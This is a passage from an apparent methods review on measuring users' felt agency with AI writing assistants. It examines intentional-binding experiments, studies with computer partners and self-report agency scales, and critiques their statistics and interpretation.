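P(link | timing) ∝ P(timing | link) × P(link).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that her timing errors have a standard deviation of 60 ms for the press and 80 ms for the tone. She expects no gap, give or take 10 ms, and the real gap is 250 ms. On a trial where she assumes a link, her perceived time of the press moves 89 ms towards the tone, and that of the tone moves 158 ms towards the press. If she assumes a link on three trials in ten, the shifts average 27 and 48 ms, which gives about 74 ms of binding in total. If something leads her to assume a link on five trials in ten,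 binding rises to about 124 ms.

These equations have no term for intention. Intention can still affect the shifts indirectly, because acting on purpose gives people a good reason to think that they caused what came next, but other things can give them a good reason too. The equations also contain quantities unrelated to agency, such as her timing error for the tone. If a crisper sound halved that error, and she still assumed a link on three trials in ten, the tone's average shift would fall from 48 to 23 ms and the press's would rise from 27 to 51 ms.

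The same equations can also move events apart, because the bracketed term becomes negative when the sensed gap is shorter than the expected one. Legaspi and Toyoizumi explained the twitch result this way in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019). In the 2002 experiment, people's baseline errors made the sensed gap between twitch and tone 182 ms instead of 250 ms. If people expected about 230 ms, the model predicts that they would perceive the twitch and tone as further apart. The sensed gap for the voluntary press was 259 ms, so the model predicts that they would perceive the press and tone as closer together. Both predictions match the direction of the results, and the model doesn't treat intention as special.

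Tanaka's own data only partly support this explanation. He tested 76 people online with the clock method, using delays of 0, 250 and 500 ms, and compared twelve models. Causal inference models best explained the judgments of 56 people. But the expected gap was close to zero, and people showed binding overall even when the tone came immediately, so it is doubtful that an expected gap of 230 ms explains the twitch result. Tanaka also didn't include involuntary movements, so his experiment can't show whether intention adds anything.

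A model in which people sometimes reported the wrong event, such as the time of the tone when asked about the press, best described another 15 people. Tanaka fitted this model to everyone's data together and estimated that people made this error on about 4% of trials. With a delay of 250 ms, that would shift the average judgment of the press by 10 ms, about as large as the action binding in some experiments.

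Attention may explain much of the binding measured with the clock method. The baseline conditions contain one event and the others contain two, so the second event can draw attention away from the one people have to time. In *Distracted to a fault*, Schwarz and Weller (2022) added an unrelated event to the baseline. The clock hand briefly changed colour, and participants had to remember the colour. In 54 people, a colour change 200 to 300 ms after the key press produced 19 ms of action binding, compared with 12 ms in the standard test. When nobody pressed a key, a colour change just before a tone still made the tone seem 48 ms earlier, compared with 77 ms in the standard test. When the colour changed well after the tone, people judged the tone to be later than it was. Attention could therefore account for all of the action binding in this experiment and more than half of the outcome binding.

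### Binding and what people report

Binding might still be useful if it varied with people's reports of agency, whatever its mechanism. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) asked 78 people to press a key that caused a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms, and to reproduce the interval. After each block, participants rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that their presses had produced the tones. The correlations between binding and this rating were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays, none significant. Correlations between binding at different delays ranged from 0.41 to 0.72, so noise alone can't explain the low correlations with the ratings.

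The study was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 but not a much weaker one. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.17 runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.38. Dewey and Knoblich also note that it was fairly obvious who was causing the tones, which may have made the ratings less sensitive.

Other researchers have had similar results. Schwarz and Weller list Saito and colleagues (2015) among several who found little evidence of a correlation, and Imaizumi and Tanno as an exception. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) found no relation between binding and a questionnaire about general sense of agency, in patients or in healthy people. Siebertz and Jansen, who are sometimes cited here too, correlated the clock method with interval estimation but did not correlate either method with ratings.

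An evaluator who compares two assistants needs to know whether binding changes when something changes how much agency people feel. A correlation across people is not the best test of this. Heart rate and felt effort both rise when someone runs faster, even if the runners with the highest heart rates are not the ones who feel most exhausted. Binding and ratings of agency do sometimes change together. *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* (Ma, Hommel and Chen, 2019) reports a pilot study in which greater consistency in the task raised both. In the main experiments, everybody had 50% consistency after earlier experience of either 100% or 0%. The earlier experience affected both measures in the same way when there was a short break in between, but without the break its effect on the ratings reversed and its effect on binding did not.

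In other experiments, reported agency and binding differed more sharply. Participants in the studies by Gutzeit and Suzuki reported different amounts of agency but showed the same binding. In Mariano's study, people reported more agency for active movements whether or not the virtual hands moved, but binding appeared in only one of the groups. Dewey and Knoblich describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which one person started a movement and a second person's hand moved passively with it. Both people showed binding, but only the one who started the movement reported agency.

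Many researchers take such results as evidence of two kinds of agency. They think binding reflects the feeling of agency and ratings reflect the judgment, so they see no reason to expect the two measures to agree. For this reason, Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, looked for a dissociation in a task where actions only sometimes caused outcomes, and found one. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (2023) interprets a lack of correlation in the same way.

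The other reading is that binding doesn't measure agency. Both readings predict that binding won't correlate with ratings, so the missing correlations can't decide between them. If a researcher counts agreement with ratings as support for binding, and disagreement as a discovery about the structure of agency, neither result can count against binding. The two-kinds reading needs separate evidence that binding follows the feeling of agency. The hypnosis result is such evidence, and so are the findings, which Mariano and colleagues cite, of abnormal binding in people with schizophrenia who believe that someone else controls their actions. The evidence against this reading is that the clock method and interval estimation don't correlate with each other, though they should if both measured the same feeling.

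The debate was still open in January 2026, when *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* described these measures as proxies that don't directly address the subjective side of agency. The second reading seems closer to the truth, although agency probably does affect binding in some conditions, as it affects heart rate or reaction time. Too many other things also affect binding for a researcher to infer the amount of agency from the number of milliseconds.

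### Binding and decisions

For AI assistants, the agency that matters most is often agency over a decision. Some experiments suggest that binding is stronger when people have more choice. Barlas and Obhi (2013) gave people one, three or seven buttons to choose from, and found the most binding with seven and the least with one. Binding also shrinks under coercion. But Tanaka cites studies that found binding after forced actions and for unintended outcomes, so binding doesn't require a free decision.

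Binding also doesn't seem to depend much on whether people get the result they had in mind. Gutzeit and colleagues describe an experiment by Desantis and colleagues in which binding was no stronger when participants could predict exactly which tone their press would cause than when they could predict only that it would cause a tone. If this holds for text, a phrase that says what the writer meant might produce no more binding than one that doesn't.

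According to Schwarz and Weller, people show some binding between deliberately not acting and what follows, though less than when they act. They used to think intention and causality explained this, but now suspect attention. They also report that people who press a key to prevent something from happening have a strong sense of agency but show no action binding, perhaps because no second event follows. Similarly, a writer who dismisses an assistant's bad suggestion has exercised judgment but may show no binding.

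Even the effect of the number of buttons is hard to interpret. More options may change how long people think and where they look, and mental effort also affects binding. Howard and colleagues found weaker binding when people had to remember eight letters instead of two. Choosing between buttons that all do the same thing also has little to do with goals or judgment. Suppose an assistant offers three replies to the dinner invitation, and all of them accept. The user has more options than with a single draft, and binding might be stronger, but the assistant has made the decision to accept.

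### Comparisons that an evaluator can make

In the earlier example, binding was 80 ms with assistant A and 50 ms with assistant B. The evaluator could add a passive condition, in which a device presses the user's finger down on the Tab key after a signal that makes the moment predictable. If binding in that condition were 70 ms with A and 40 ms with B, the voluntary press would add 10 ms with either assistant, and the 30 ms difference between them would come from something else, such as the sound or the animation. If binding in the passive condition were 40 ms with both, the voluntary press would add 40 ms with A and only 10 ms with B, and the evaluator could reasonably suspect a difference in felt agency. Ratings from the same trials could support that interpretation.

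An evaluator could also reasonably keep the press, the phrase and the delay the same and change only what users believe, by telling one group that the phrases come from their own old messages and another that an AI system wrote them. A difference in binding would show that this belief affects how closely people link the press to the text, but it would not by itself show that one group felt more in control.

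Several other comparisons are best avoided:

- **Pressing Tab and watching a phrase appear by itself.** These differ in movement, touch, predictability and attention as well as agency.
- **Assistants with different delays, sounds or animations.** Each of these can change binding directly.
- **Equal binding as proof of equal agency.** In Gutzeit's second experiment, binding was the same when people felt responsible and when they did not.
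- **Suggestions that steer users and suggestions that don't.** Binding can't show whose judgment settled the matter.

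## What laboratory tests have found when a machine helps or acts

In most binding experiments, people press a key that does only one thing. In 2012, two teams used tasks in which a computer did part of the work, and both found less binding as the computer did more. In later experiments, people have given a computer orders or shared a task with one. They have usually rated their own control lower when the computer had more control, but binding has fallen in some experiments, stayed the same in others and risen in others.

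### The experiments of 2012

In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) first had participants cause a beep either by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm, where a contact microphone picked up the vibration. Binding was stronger for the arm. According to Limerick and colleagues, one possible reason is that people also feel the tap on their arm, which gives them an extra cue that they acted. The input device changed binding even though participants had no more to decide with one than with the other, so an evaluator shouldn't test one assistant on a touchscreen and another on a keyboard.

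In the second experiment, participants clicked on targets with a mouse while the computer helped them aim. A tone followed each click after a random delay, and participants estimated the delay. They still showed binding with mild assistance, but significantly less with medium and high assistance. Binding fell even though the computer was helping them hit the target they wanted and they made the final click themselves. But "mild" and "medium" describe how strongly this software helped with aiming, so they don't correspond to any amount of help with writing a letter.

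*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used a flight simulator. When an alarm warned of a conflict with another aircraft, participants chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. They then estimated the time between that press and a signal showing whether they had avoided the conflict. The simulator had four levels of automation, from none to a level at which participants only watched. Wen and colleagues report that the estimates grew gradually with the level of automation, without a sharp drop like the one in the mouse task. Binding was also related to participants' reports of their agency, and Limerick and colleagues note that it still occurred with a delay of 2,250 ms.

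The comparison between the lowest and highest levels of automation is weak evidence, because people pressed a button at only one of them. The levels in between are more relevant to AI assistants, because the system took over only part of the task. However, participants with less to do may also pay less attention, which can itself change binding.

Limerick and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which participants aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them low, medium or full control, and then pulled a trigger. Binding was weaker when participants had less control, but only on trials where they missed the target. So losing some control over a movement may not reduce people's sense of agency if they get what they were aiming for, although this is hard to reconcile with the loss of binding in Coyle's mouse task.

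### Telling a computer what to do

People who use a writing assistant mostly give it instructions and wait for the result. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied a very simple version of this by adapting an experiment by Pfister and colleagues. In that earlier experiment, one person pressed a key, a second person responded by pressing another key, and the second press had an effect. The first person showed binding for the second person's press, but neither showed binding for the final effect.

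Didion and colleagues replaced the second person with a computer that spoke in a synthetic voice. In their first experiment, which they ran online, a trial went as follows:

1. The participant pressed a key, and a beep followed after 200 to 700 ms.
2. After another 300 to 700 ms, the computer said "up", "down", "left" or "right".
3. After another 200 to 700 ms, a square on the screen moved in that direction.
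4. The participant estimated one of the three intervals. They knew beforehand which one.

In the *specific* condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated their choice. In the *general* condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Everyone did 60 trials in each condition after 40 practice trials with feedback.

In the second experiment, participants played a small game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. Didion and colleagues removed the beep, so the computer's voice now responded directly to the key press. They also occasionally asked participants to rate, from 0 to 4, how much they felt they had caused the ghost to move in the last round.

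The table shows how people judged each interval, after a correction for its real length. A negative number means they judged it shorter than the correction predicted.

| Experiment | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First (35 people analysed) | Key press to beep | Below zero (p < 0.001) |
| | Beep to voice | Not clearly different from zero (p = 0.33) |
| | Voice to movement | Above zero (p = 0.005) |
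| Second (47 people analysed) | Key press to voice | −42 ms (p = 0.006) |
| | Voice to movement | +31 ms (p = 0.059) |

These estimates did not differ significantly between specific and general instructions in either experiment. But the type of instruction clearly affected what people said. In the second experiment, participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they chose the direction, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer chose it. This was true even when the computer's choice won them points, so they weren't just taking credit for good luck.

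Didion and colleagues conclude that people had a feeling of agency over the computer's spoken response but not over the final movement, though they could still judge that they had caused the movement. The claim about judgment is much better supported than the claim about feeling.

One problem is that the first interval begins with a key press and the last one doesn't. In the second experiment, people's estimates of the two intervals differed by about 73 ms, but the first ran from a finger movement to a sound and the last from a sound to something on the screen. A spoken word also takes time, so people who counted from the start of "left" would have given longer estimates than people who counted from the end. Any of these differences could affect the estimates without affecting agency.

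Another problem is what zero means. People's errors depended on how long the real interval was, so Didion and colleagues fitted a regression line that predicted the error from the length. They then analysed the residuals, which are the parts of the errors that the line didn't predict:

residual = (estimate − real interval) − error predicted from the real interval.

The paper doesn't state whether the researchers fitted one line to all the intervals together. If they did, the residuals had to average zero across the whole experiment, whatever people perceived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people underestimated the first interval by 90 ms and the second by 20 ms. Ignoring the adjustment for length, the line would predict the average underestimate of 55 ms for both intervals. The residuals would then be −35 and +35 ms, so the second interval would appear to show no binding, even though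 people had underestimated both.

The results of −42 and +31 ms are similar in size and opposite in sign, as a pooled regression would tend to make them. Didion and colleagues report that the raw errors gave similar patterns, but those errors could still all be below zero or all above it. Even a raw error of zero would be inconclusive, because the experiments had no control condition in which the same events happened without the participant's key press.

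The last interval was also probably the wrong one to measure, because it ran from the computer's action to the effect of that action. The natural interval for testing whether people feel that their own key press moved the ghost is from the key press to the movement, and nobody estimated that interval.

The comparison between specific and general instructions avoids most of these problems because the intervals were the same in both conditions. It suggests that binding didn't depend much on who chose the direction, though 47 people are too few to rule out a small effect. The ratings did depend on who chose. Participants caused the ghost to move in both conditions, since it stayed still until they pressed a key, but they seem to have taken a question about causing the movement as a question about choosing it.

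Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add friction so that users stop to consider their responsibility for what they tell a computer to do, but their experiments didn't test this. Making people reflect might change their ratings, but it wouldn't by itself give them more control over the result.

### A partner that could step in

Some assistants act without waiting for an instruction. An autocomplete system, for example, may finish a sentence at any moment, including when the writer already knows how it ends. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, tested whether it matters that a machine could act, even when it doesn't.

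Participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but if they waited too long, it turned red and they lost the maximum. A tone sounded when they pressed, and the circle turned green 600 to 1,000 ms later. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought that delay had lasted, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

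In one condition, participants worked alone. In another, they worked with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that Le and colleagues introduced as an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that responded on 30% of trials, and only once the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size. The analysis left out every trial on which Bobby acted, so it compared the participants' own presses with and without a partner that might have pressed instead.

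The second experiment had longer delays and added a control condition, in which Bobby's face appeared in a corner of the screen and people were told that it was watching but couldn't act. If a partner's presence alone changed people's answers, this condition should have changed them too.

The intervals in the table are the reproduced time divided by the real time, so a lower number means more binding.

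| Condition | Experiment 1 (123 people): interval | Experiment 1: control rating | Experiment 2 (102 people): interval | Experiment 2: control rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.98 | 69 | 0.89 | 72 |
| Bobby watches | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 | 70 |
| Bobby can act | 0.91 | 63 | 0.84 | 62 |

When Bobby could act, participants rated their control lower but showed more binding. The increase in binding was small, equivalent to roughly 50 ms in each experiment (0.24 and 0.28 standard deviations). The first experiment provided only weak evidence for it, with a Bayes factor of 2.3, but the increase appeared again in the second. An evaluator who measured only binding would have concluded that Bobby increased people's sense of agency, although the ratings pointed to a decrease.

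People rated their control about as high in the control condition, when Bobby only watched, as when they were alone, and significantly lower when Bobby could act. Binding in the control condition fell between the other two conditions and didn't differ significantly from either (p = 0.16 and p = 0.20). Le and colleagues conclude that both effects depended on Bobby's ability to act. Their data show this for the ratings, but the binding results are inconclusive.

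They explain the lower ratings by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when somebody else could also act. Earlier experiments found the same drop with a human partner and with a robot. In Ciardo and colleagues' robot studies, a mechanical pump that could also intervene didn't lower people's ratings, so it may matter whether a machine seems to have intentions. Yet in Le's first experiment, people who were more inclined to see human qualities in machines didn't differ from others in their ratings or binding.

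To explain the binding result, Le and colleagues suggest that participants had more choice with Bobby, because they could let Bobby press, whereas alone they had to press or lose the maximum. Le and colleagues also suggest that the brain may mark one's own actions more strongly when they could be confused with someone else's. On this view, ratings reflect how people assign responsibility, and binding reflects how strongly they link an action to its effect.

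The timing of the presses could also explain the results. Bobby acted only when the circle was large, which removed some of the trials on which participants would have pressed late. Their remaining presses may therefore have come earlier on average than those they made alone. Le and colleagues checked that the number of presses explained neither result, but pressing earlier could still have affected participants' sense of time.

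The lower ratings may not have been a mistake. On every trial in the analysis, the participant had stopped the circle, and a message on the screen had just confirmed it. But with Bobby ready to act, the circle might have stopped anyway, so the participant had slightly less actual agency over the result. The drop in ratings fits that loss of agency, whereas binding changed in the opposite direction. The ratings were far from exact, though. In the first experiment, people who only watched the circle stop by itself still rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average.

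Other experiments with computer partners disagree with Le's result on binding. Limerick and colleagues describe a study by Obhi and Hall in which a participant and a hidden partner both pressed keys to cause a tone. Participants showed binding with a human partner whether or not they had caused the tone, but showed none with a computer partner, even when the experimenters told them they had caused it. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, had people press a button through force-feedback devices, alone or physically coupled to a person or a computer. The type of partner made no overall difference to binding. People who reported more agency also showed more binding when paired with another person, but not when paired with a computer.

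A computer partner has removed binding in one task, left it unchanged in another and increased it in a third. Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what they will feel and see. That might explain some of the difference between these results, because the partners in the three tasks differed greatly in how they interfered with the participant's movement.

### Instructions, explanations and sham help

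Sometimes the machine gives the instructions. Edwards (2025), in *Social influences on the sense of agency*, asked students to press a left or right key, which caused a tone 100, 400 or 700 ms later. They chose the key themselves or followed spoken instructions from either an experimenter in the room or an animated chatbot called Cogito. Forty students estimated the delays, and another 40 rated how much they felt they had caused the tone.

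| Who chose the key | Average estimated delay | Average rating (1 to 9, converted back from squared scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 434 ms | 6.3 |
| Experimenter | 457 ms | 5.5 |
| Chatbot | 466 ms | 5.4 |

People rated their agency lower when the experimenter or the chatbot chose the key than when they chose it themselves. They also gave longer estimates with the chatbot than with a free choice, which suggests less binding. But the chatbot never differed significantly from the human experimenter on either measure. The thesis ranks agency as lowest under the chatbot because a test for a linear trend across the three conditions was significant. With three evenly spaced conditions, that test gives the middle one, the experimenter, no weight. It therefore compares only free choice with the chatbot, and can't show that a chatbot reduces agency more than a person does. The test statistics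 for the trend and for the direct comparison of free choice with the chatbot are practically identical (2.69 and 2.7 for the estimates).

The conditions also differed in pace, since people choosing freely could press when they liked, while those following instructions had to wait for a voice and respond to it. The lower ratings are still informative because the key press caused the tone in every condition. As in Didion's game, people's answers about causing something seem to have reflected who made the decision.

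*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, compared participants' ratings of control when they drove a simulated car themselves and when an AI system assisted them. The system gave no explanation, one of two kinds of explanation (proximal or distal), or both. Automation lowered the ratings, and explanations partly restored them, especially when the system gave both kinds. Explanations raised the ratings less when participants had stated what they wanted and the outcome didn't match it. If an explanation can raise felt control without changing the system's choices, an evaluator can't take a higher rating as a sign that users have more influence.

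Believing that an AI system is helping might affect people even when there is no such system. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) analysed brain recordings from 27 people who turned over cards to win or lose points. In one condition, the experimenters claimed that a system was monitoring the participants' brains and playing inaudible sounds to improve their choices. No such system was running, but only one participant completely disbelieved the claim when asked afterwards.

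Villa and colleagues' recordings don't establish their claim that people felt less agency when they believed a sham AI system was helping them. Alpha and low beta brain waves had slightly higher power when people thought they had help. The researchers cite earlier work linking higher power in these waves to more agency, which would imply that the sham system increased it. Parts of their discussion also describe the power as lower with the supposed AI, contrary to their results. They collected neither control ratings nor binding measurements, so they can't tell which interpretation is right. Brain waves also change with attention and fatigue, so an evaluator would do better to ask people how much control they feel.

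### What may carry over to writing assistants

People report more agency when their own choice determines the result, and this is probably the finding that transfers best to AI assistants. It appeared in both Didion's game and Edwards's key-pressing task, which otherwise had little in common. A user who types "decline, and suggest lunch next week" should therefore report more agency over the reply than one who types "What should I say to this?" The difference may be smaller than in the laboratory, because even a detailed prompt leaves most of the wording to the assistant, whereas an arrow key determined everything about the ghost's movement.

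The drop in ratings when a partner could act may also carry over to AI assistants, since it has appeared with humans, a robot and an emoji. Writers might feel less control with autocomplete on, even over sentences they typed entirely by themselves. A researcher could test this by turning autocomplete on for one group and off for another, then comparing their ratings for sentences written without any suggestion. The same might happen with an agent that can send emails without asking, though people who have come to rely on such an agent may react differently from participants who spent ten minutes with Bobby.

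Explanations could easily have a similar effect in writing, because language models produce them fluently. An assistant that gives a good reason for accepting an invitation may leave the user feeling more in control of a decision the assistant has just influenced. This is a guess extrapolated from a driving task, but it justifies recording which explanations users saw.

The binding results are much harder to apply to AI assistants. Berberian's experiment suggests that people who merely approve a system's decision may show less binding between the approval and its effect, a situation similar to pressing "Approve" on an agent's plan. Coyle's threshold between mild and medium assistance has no equivalent in text. Since a computer partner can apparently increase or decrease binding, we have no good basis for predicting how an AI writing partner would affect it.

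None of these experiments measured binding while people wrote freely with an AI system. Villa and colleagues reviewed human-computer interaction research from 2003 to 2023 and found 27 relevant papers on agency and technologies that extend human abilities. Only one, Coyle's, had measured binding. They searched two databases and didn't look specifically for writing studies, so their review doesn't rule out that such a study exists. It also didn't include Berberian's experiment, which appeared in a general science journal.

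## How to ask users how much control they felt

A question about control takes a few seconds to answer and works for a task of any length, so it suits writing with an assistant much better than a timing test does. But people interpret the question in their own way. In Didion's game and Edwards's key-pressing task, participants seem to have answered a question about whether they had caused something as if it asked whether they had chosen it. An evaluator therefore has to decide exactly what users will rate, and then when to ask and how many items to use.

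### What to rate

The words "agency" and "control" are too vague to settle what to ask users. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction and found explicit definitions in only 58. Researchers used "agency" and "autonomy" to mean a sense of control, material independence or matters of identity. Some focused on carrying out a task and others on deciding what to do. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether an assistant reduces agency only because they mean different things by the word.

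Asking about agency and control separately doesn't help much. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), participants replied to emails without AI, with an assistant they prompted, and with one that asked them questions and used the answers to draft a reply. They rated both agency and control lowest with the assistant that asked questions. Participants agreed almost completely with one another on how the three conditions ranked for agency (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) and for control (0.89), though these statistics imply a sample of only about 12.

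*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between people's average ratings of agency and control. The eight participants used a system that shows its assumptions about a prompt before it generates a picture, story or video. Eight people are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but users seem to treat the two words as near-synonyms.

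A question about control is better if it names what users should rate. In the dinner invitation example, this could be the choice ("I decided whether to accept"), the action ("I controlled when the message went out") or the result ("My instructions determined what the draft said").

Researchers should also check that each item measures agency. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) includes "I understood why the system recommended this content" in its measure of sense of agency. A clear explanation would raise that item's score even if it gave users no more influence over the recommendations.

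### When to ask

Le and colleagues collected ratings after every trial. These ratings can show which suggestions make people feel less in control, but they interrupt the writing and may prompt people to watch for the assistant's influence. Didion and colleagues reduced this problem by asking only occasionally.

Ratings at the end of a session don't interrupt it, but people have to remember and average their impressions of the whole session. Wang and Pushkarna's participants worked for half an hour and then filled in a questionnaire with 80 ratings of agency, ownership, control and authorship, plus 20 comparisons with their usual tools. Probably no one had 80 separate impressions to report, which may partly explain the high correlations.

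For email, asking a few questions after each message is a reasonable compromise, because the user still remembers the message and the questions don't interrupt the writing.

### One item or several

A single item is quick, but one careless or unusual reading of it can change the score. Averaging several items reduces this noise. If *k* items have an average correlation of r̄ with each other, the reliability of their average is

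reliability = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

If the items have an average correlation of 0.4 with each other, one item has a reliability of 0.40 and a four-item scale has a reliability of 0.73. But adding items helps only if they measure the same thing, and users can answer similar questions about control differently.

Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, gave 42 people a game in which they shot at passing UFOs by pressing a button, tapping a touchpad or tapping their own arm. After three minutes with each input method, players answered three questions about control: whether they felt in control of the movements, "the degree of control" they felt, and how much their press or tap had caused the spacecraft to shoot. An earlier experiment with different people found 96 ms of binding for the arm, 54 ms for the button and 41 ms for the touchpad.

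The arm scored higher than the touchpad on all three questions, by 0.43 to 0.75 standard deviations, which matches the binding results. But it didn't score higher than the button on any of them, and on the "degree of control" question the button scored 0.40 standard deviations higher. Players also hit more targets with the button (96%, vs. 92% for the other devices). The hit rate correlated with the "degree of control" rating (r = 0.22) and about as strongly with ratings of how easy the device was to use. It didn't correlate significantly with ratings on the other two questions.

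Bergström and colleagues conclude that other parts of the user experience affect ratings of control, and that neither ratings nor binding should be used alone to measure an interface's quality. The correlation with hit rate is modest evidence, since its p-value of 0.015 seems to treat three answers from each player as independent. Players also found the arm sensor much more creative and captivating than the other devices, so novelty may have raised its control ratings. Still, only answers to the most general question correlated with performance, which is a good reason not to rely on such a question alone.

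### The Sense of Agency Scale

The best-known questionnaire with "sense of agency" in its name, *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017), is meant to measure people's general beliefs about whether they control their bodies, minds and immediate surroundings, not how much control they felt while using an assistant. Tapal, Oren and colleagues wrote 36 statements, had 236 students rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and kept 13, partly on the basis of those ratings. The 13 items formed two groups, or factors. The loadings in the table show how strongly each item belongs to its factor.

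| Factor | Item | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Positive agency | Things I do are subject only to my free will | 0.80 |
| | I am in full control of what I do | 0.66 |
| | I plan my behavior from start to finish (paraphrased) | 0.63 |
| | The decision whether and when to act is within my hands | 0.53 |
| | I am completely responsible for everything that results from my actions | 0.51 |
| | I am the author of my actions | 0.44 |
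| Negative agency | My actions just happen without my intention | 0.71 |
| | My movements are automatic—my body simply makes them | 0.69 |
| | Nothing I do is actually voluntary | 0.57 |
| | The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me | 0.56 |
| | When I act, I feel like a robot that someone else is steering (paraphrased) | 0.52 |
| | I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else | 0.44 |
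| | The consequences of my actions feel like they don't logically follow my actions | 0.38 |

Reliability was 0.78 for the positive items and 0.76 for the negative ones. Tapal and colleagues dropped the "author" and "consequences" items because each belonged partly to both factors, and a second sample of 408 people then gave similar values.

The two factors correlated at only −0.39, so people who agreed that they were in control didn't always disagree with statements that they lacked control. Tapal and colleagues interpret the negative factor as a kind of helplessness, and it correlated with fatalism (0.35) while the positive factor did not. However, the factors also separate the positively worded items from the negatively worded ones, and some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, which could produce part of this pattern.

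### From general beliefs to one session

The scale is a poor choice for comparing assistants because its scores are meant to be stable. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, their new scores correlated with their first scores at 0.78 and 0.74, after correction for measurement error. An evaluator needs scores that can change within an hour. A user who thinks an assistant took over an email she was writing can still truthfully agree that she is in full control of what she does, because one email is a tiny part of what she does.

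If two groups use different assistants, they may score differently on this scale only because they contain different people. Scores on the negative items, for example, correlated at 0.35 with obsessive-compulsive symptoms even after Tapal and colleagues controlled for related traits. The scale could still be useful if given before the session, as a background variable that explains some of the variation in later ratings. Tapal and colleagues used a Hebrew version and warn that an English one needs its own validation.

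Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, adapted the scale to household robots. They wrote six items, on control, intention, predictability, free will, decision making and responsibility. Twenty-one people used these items to rate four robots described to them, from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings their statistical model implies.

| Robot | Sense of agency |
|---|---|
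| The user steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself after learning from the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it by remote control | 1.4 |

The items now concern a particular machine, but nobody used one, so the ratings show what people expected to feel. Yang and colleagues averaged the six items. The items' reliability was high (0.85), but that is easier to get when the robots differ as obviously as these did. The average can also hide differences between items, which matter most for an assistant. A robot that follows the user's demonstrations might score high on decision making and low on control over its movements.

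People who expressed trust in the hired operator gave ratings about 1.25 points higher, though trusting an operator doesn't give anyone more control over the robot. Some participants also said that buying the robot and deciding to use it would increase their sense of agency, but those decisions are different from the ones the robot makes during a task.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) asked people about a task they had just done. The 24 participants steered a robot arm with a joystick while a computer supplied between 0 and 100% of the direction. The attempts came in pairs, and after each pair participants rated four statements about the second attempt, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". All four ratings got worse as the computer's share grew, although the arm took shorter paths.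 An evaluator could use similar statements about a draft written with an AI assistant.

The Sense of Agency Rating Scale, developed for hypnosis, is also about one specific experience. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* gives a general version with ten items, but one of its two factors is how effortless the experience felt. An assistant reduces effort by doing some of the work, so a high score on that factor would be hard to interpret.

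### What distorts the ratings

People report feeling more control when a task goes well. In an experiment in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), participants pressed keys to steer a moving dot into a square. When the computer ignored their wrong commands, they performed better and reported more agency, even though the dot responded to fewer of their key presses.

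In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) separated success from skill. Participants steered a dot to a target that changed colour unpredictably, and each trial succeeded or failed depending on the target's colour when the dot arrived. Participants rated their control over the dot higher after successes than after failures, although their steering had been almost the same.

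Collier's participants, by contrast, reported less agency when help improved their performance. This may be because Wen's computer only left out mistakes, whereas Collier's moved the arm in directions people hadn't chosen. If so, an assistant that quietly corrects typos might raise felt control, and one that adds an offer of lunch to a message might lower it. In either case, evaluators should collect the ratings before users learn how their message was received, and should compare assistants on messages of similar quality.

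People also tend to report more control when an action is easier to choose. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* reports three experiments that made choosing harder, by making what people saw harder to process, making it ambiguous, or provoking conflicting responses. Judgments of agency fell in all three. A ready-made reply makes choosing easier, so it might raise a user's rating even if it also determines what she says. This hasn't been shown for text, but asking a separate question about effort would help an evaluator spot it.

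Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Wang and Pushkarna recruited colleagues at their own institution, gave them a demonstration, and said that their answers would help refine the system. The first question about the system listed "augmented my sense of agency" as the first answer option. The average agency rating was 4.09 out of 5, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether any of this raised the rating. Evaluators can reduce the risk by calling the assistants A and B and not revealing which one is new. They could also measure the effect by giving two groups the same assistant, telling only one that its purpose is to keep users in charge, and comparing their ratings.

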